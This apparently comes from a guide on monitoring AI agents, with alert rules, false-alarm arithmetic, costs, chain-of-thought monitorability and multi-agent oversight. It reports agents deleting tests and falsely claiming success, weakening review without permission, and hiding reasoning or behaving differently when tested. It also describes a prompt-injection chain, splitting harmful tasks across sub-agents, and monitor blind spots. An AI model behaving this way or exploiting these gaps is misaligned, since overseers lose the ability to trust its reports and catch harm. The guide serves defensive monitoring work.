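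### Signals worth an alert

Simple rules can pick up many problems without a model. The table gives a possible rule for each of the main signals.

| Signal | Possible rule for the shop | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rate | A run costs twice the usual amount | The bug is hard to find |
| Repeated actions | The same command gives the same result three times | The agent is waiting for a slow service |
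| Lack of progress | Two attempts leave the test results unchanged | The agent is ruling out possible causes |
| Unusual access | The agent tries to open something not on the task's list | A colleague has moved a shared file |
| Unexpected contact | One agent reads a file that another has written outside the agreed places | Two agents use the same temporary folder |

A spending alert should compare a loop with its own history, because a token count means little without a normal range. Lulla and colleagues cite a report of excessive token use in which a loop that repaired CI failures consumed roughly eight million tokens in 48 hours. The shop's agents read 27.6 million tokens in one morning, over eight attempts of 50 turns each, which is normal for them.

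That comparison misses slow growth. If spending rises by 2% a day, no single day looks unusual, but daily spending doubles in 35 days. The shop also needs a fixed spending limit.

Contact between agents is harder to define than spending because agents can exchange messages through any file, issue or web page that one can write to and another can read. It is easier to list the permitted channels, such as the state file and messages from a coordinator, and raise an alert for anything else.

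### A second model that reads transcripts

Rules miss problems nobody anticipated. Developers typically have one leading AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used this method on 8,600 real coding sessions at the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported the conversion as complete with a green tick. This would not have broken a spending or access rule.

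For each kind of misbehaviour, Transluce gave the model a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. The model recorded whether the behaviour occurred, whether the case was a close call and whether it was severe. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

In sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset, agents severely overstated their success 1.8% of the time and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission 1.9% of the time. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. A team therefore can't use another group's rate to predict how many alerts it will get.

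How a monitor receives the transcript can change its verdict. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), monitors failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared as their own earlier reply in the conversation than when a user presented them in a new context. Telling the monitor that the same model had produced the action did not by itself cause the bias. The shop should therefore start a new session for the monitor and give it the transcript as material to review.

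A new session doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself. If night-3 misunderstands what a command does, a monitor running the same model may misunderstand it too. A model from another family is safer, although models from different families also share some mistakes.

Transcripts can also contain prompt injections. The monitor's only tool should therefore be one for raising an alert, and its approval should never cancel a pause that a fixed rule has started.

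### Why most alerts are false

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day. One action in 100,000 is harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The agents take 500,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. The monitor catches 4.5 of those on average and raises about 500 false alarms. Only 4.5 of every 504.5 alerts are real, or 0.9%. If r is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, then

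share of alerts that are real = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. At five minutes per alert, the company's reviewers must spend 42 hours a day reading alerts to find four or five real cases, and they still miss one harmful action every two days. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of its current level.

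If a monitor with the same error rates judged whole sessions for a more common problem, such as the severe faults found in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, about 95% of its alerts would be real. A vendor's claim about the share of alerts that are real therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how common the problem was in its test.

Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999% of the company's actions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting missed cases and false alarms separately. It mainly tests monitors that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, because expensive ones are impractical for constant use. One small Qwen3 model missed far more misbehaviour than a version of the same size that reasons before answering, so the cheapest setup may not be worth the savings.

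At the company's rates, the shop's 400 actions a morning would produce a false alarm every two or three days. Over 250 mornings, Dana would see about 100 false alarms and probably one real alert. By then she may be dismissing alerts out of habit, as people do with permission requests. Lulla and colleagues list this kind of notification fatigue among the known failures of loops.

### Shortening the list

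The company can group alerts by run, so that one person reads them together. This probably saves work, because false alarms are likely to cluster when an agent repeats the same harmless action. Suppose each agent's 500 daily actions consist of ten runs of 50. If each affected run has ten false alarms, people have only 50 runs to read to cover all 500 false alarms. If the false alarms occurred at random, they would fall in about 488 runs, and grouping would save almost nothing.

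Ranking puts the most suspicious runs first, so people can stop when they run out of time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on runs where agents reported success on tasks they had not completed. When people could read only the top 10% of runs, a simple detector based on the words in the transcript found 72% of the false successes, while the best model judge found 13%. The judges tended to accept an agent's confident claim that it had finished.

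Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. That is good for a ranking, but the share of false alarms depends on how common false successes are. The figures imply that they made up about 7% of the runs. If only one run in 10,000 were a false success, a detector with the same error rates would be right about roughly one flag in 750.

A second screen can review the alerts from the first. The table is based on the assumptions that the second screen clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alerts. It is also based on the assumptions that ranking puts 80% of the real alerts in the top 50, that each harmful action is in a different run, and that every case takes five minutes to read.

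| Method | Cases a day | Real cases | Share real | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 504.5 | 4.5 | 0.9% | 42 hours |
| Group by run | 54.5 | 4.5 | 8% | 4.5 hours |
| Rank and read the top 50 | 50 | 3.6 | 7% | 4.2 hours |
| Add a second screen | 29 | 4.05 | 14% | 2.4 hours |
| Group, then add a second screen | 6.6 | 4.05 | 62% | 33 minutes |

With grouping and a second screen, one person could do the job in a morning, but the company would catch 81% of harmful actions instead of 90%. The 95% figure is optimistic if both screens use the same model, because the second is then likely to repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

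Putting the cheap screen first saves money as well. *StepShield* (2026) checks each step against fixed text patterns and calls a model only when the patterns are inconclusive. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps. At the study's price of $0.0003 per model verdict, checking all of the company's 500,000 actions with a model would cost $150 a day, while running the patterns first would reduce that to about $39. But a step that the patterns wrongly clear never reaches the model, so the team should also send the model a random sample of cleared steps.

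### Monitoring inside AI companies

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers run internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The paper calls for independent evaluators to work inside these companies and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent acting outside human control, and are themselves trustworthy.

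A monitor's coverage matters as much as its detection rate. A monitor that covers 80% of agents' work and catches 90% of the harmful actions in that work catches 72% of all harmful actions. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks at OpenAI, starting on 21 July, on a stress test that included estimating how much of its agents' work the company monitored (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

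Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to follow how well AI companies oversee their agents. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own measurements and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Without that access, a company decides for itself what counts as a monitored action or a missed alert.

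AISI had to improve its monitoring after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests, then tightened internet access and added monitoring during tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

The amount of work to monitor is also growing. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. Six more months of this growth would multiply usage by 64. If error rates stayed the same, a monitor that now raises 500 false alarms a day would then raise 32,000.

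### What monitoring costs

OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The same percentage would add $69 to the $343 that the shop spends on models in 20 mornings. Eight false alarms at five minutes each would take 40 minutes of Dana's time, worth $53.

*The Agent Knew* reports that a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before each action needs much more computing. Even in the best case, it took 4 to 8 times as much as the agent's own turn, and it took 41 to 64 times as much for agents that use only a fraction of their model's weights for each token. These figures are consistent with OpenAI's because the total depends on how often the monitor runs. A monitor that uses five times as much computing as a turn adds 20% if it reads one turn in 25.

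The shop can save money by having the monitor read each transcript once, at the end. Reading 120,000 tokens costs $0.48 on Opus 5.5, or 27% of the $1.76 that the run costs. On Sonnet 5.5 it costs $0.24 (14%), and on Haiku 5.5 about a cent. These figures exclude the monitor's output. If the monitor followed the run turn by turn, it would read about as much as the agent does and roughly double the input cost. A monitor that reads only at the end can't stop anything during the run, so the fixed rules have to do that.

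### What written reasoning still reveals

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can contain warning signs before the agent has done anything wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last.

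By the end of the year, the outlook for monitors that read a model's reasoning was worse. According to ifeng's account of AISI's report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. No model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. These monitors can't check reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

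In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a team at OpenAI that included Pachocki (2026) expects this trend to continue as models improve. The team found that better basic training on text made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that later training by trial and error could increase their control over what they write. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

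Agents may also act more carefully in tests than in a customer's loop if they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A team therefore needs to monitor agents' real work as well.

In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

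Another approach is to read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it works. *The Agent Knew* compared this with reading the model's written reasoning, using agents under pressure to keep permissions out of that reasoning. The violation rate was 45% with no monitor, 19% with a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and 22% with one that read their internal activity. Reading internal activity worked no better in this test, but it took almost no computing power.

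In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He considers this a reason to develop internal monitoring urgently. Anthropic already has monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Dana can't use this method on a model she reaches over the internet, because only the provider has access to its internal activity. She could use it on an open model that the shop runs itself.

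### Watching the group

A group of agents can do harm even if no single agent does anything that looks wrong. Suppose the shop lets each agent read up to 50 customer records per run. Twenty agents within that limit can together copy 1,000 records, which may be the whole customer list. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total.

Totals can also reveal changes that are too small to notice in one agent. Suppose an agent contacts an outside service ten times an hour on average, with a random variation whose standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. Twelve contacts in an hour would not be unusual. But if 100 independent agents each average ten, their total averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32. A rise to 1,200, an average of twelve per agent, is more than six standard deviations and would almost never happen by chance. The cause could still be harmless, such as a software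 update that makes every agent check for new files, so someone has to investigate.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) identifies a gap in systems that keep a separate log for each agent. Each agent's behaviour can look normal in its own log while the combined pattern is abnormal.

A coordinator can also divide a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. One sub-agent lists the customers, another finds their addresses and a third uploads a file. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor can miss the harm if it reads each sub-agent's record separately. It suggests watching the coordinator's record, which contains every request. If the company controls all the agents, it can also merge all the records in chronological order.

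The July agents had no such coordinator at the start, and neither did the sixteen that wrote the C compiler. For groups like these, the monitor has to watch the places where agents leave messages and files for each other.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a simulation in which harm passes from one agent to the next. An attacker sends a fraudulent email with hidden instructions to a company whose agents handle security alerts. The first agent passes the instructions on, another adds the sender to the list of trusted addresses, and the system releases the email and reports the attack as resolved. In a second version, software flags the change to the trusted list, and a model traces it back to the email, blocks it and isolates the agent that made it.

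That one change was the clearest sign of harm, and most of the first agent's work was routine. Inspecting only risky actions therefore saved tokens, but the monitor needed records from several agents to find the cause. For the same reason, an alert for the shop should include the chain of requests that led to the action. Pausing one agent may not be enough, since others may already have acted on its message.

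### Who answers for a missed alert

If an alert goes to a shared inbox, each member of the team may assume that somebody else has read it. The shop should therefore write down who is responsible for each part of the process:

- The loop's owner decides whether it may run at night and makes sure that the monitor covers everything it does.
- The monitor's owner sets the thresholds, tests them and keeps the logs.
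- The person on call responds within the agreed time and records each decision.

In a small team, Dana can hold all of these roles, but she can't be on call every night. Separating the roles also helps to find the real cause of a mistake. If she dismisses a genuine alert after 100 false ones, the monitor's owner should have to explain why the threshold produced so many. If her phone was off during her week on call, she is responsible. If nobody was scheduled to be on call, the loop's owner should not have let the loop run.

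Monitoring doesn't work if the team can't establish what happened. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. A missing log also undermines it on a small scale, because if Dana says no alert arrived and her colleague says one did, neither can prove it.

Real harm should be too rare in the shop to show whether the monitor works, so the team must test it with planted actions, such as an attempt to open a fake password file. If the monitor catches 60 varied test actions in a row, its miss rate for similar actions is probably below 5%, by the same calculation used in Dana's audits. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it is in use, so some of the planted actions should occur in the middle of ordinary runs.

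A broken monitor sends no alerts, so it looks the same as a working one on a night without problems, as does a loop that never starts. The monitor should therefore send a short message every hour to a separate program, which phones the person on call if the message doesn't arrive. A test alarm should occasionally go off at 03:00 to check whether someone answers the phone, and the team should be told in advance that one is coming that month.
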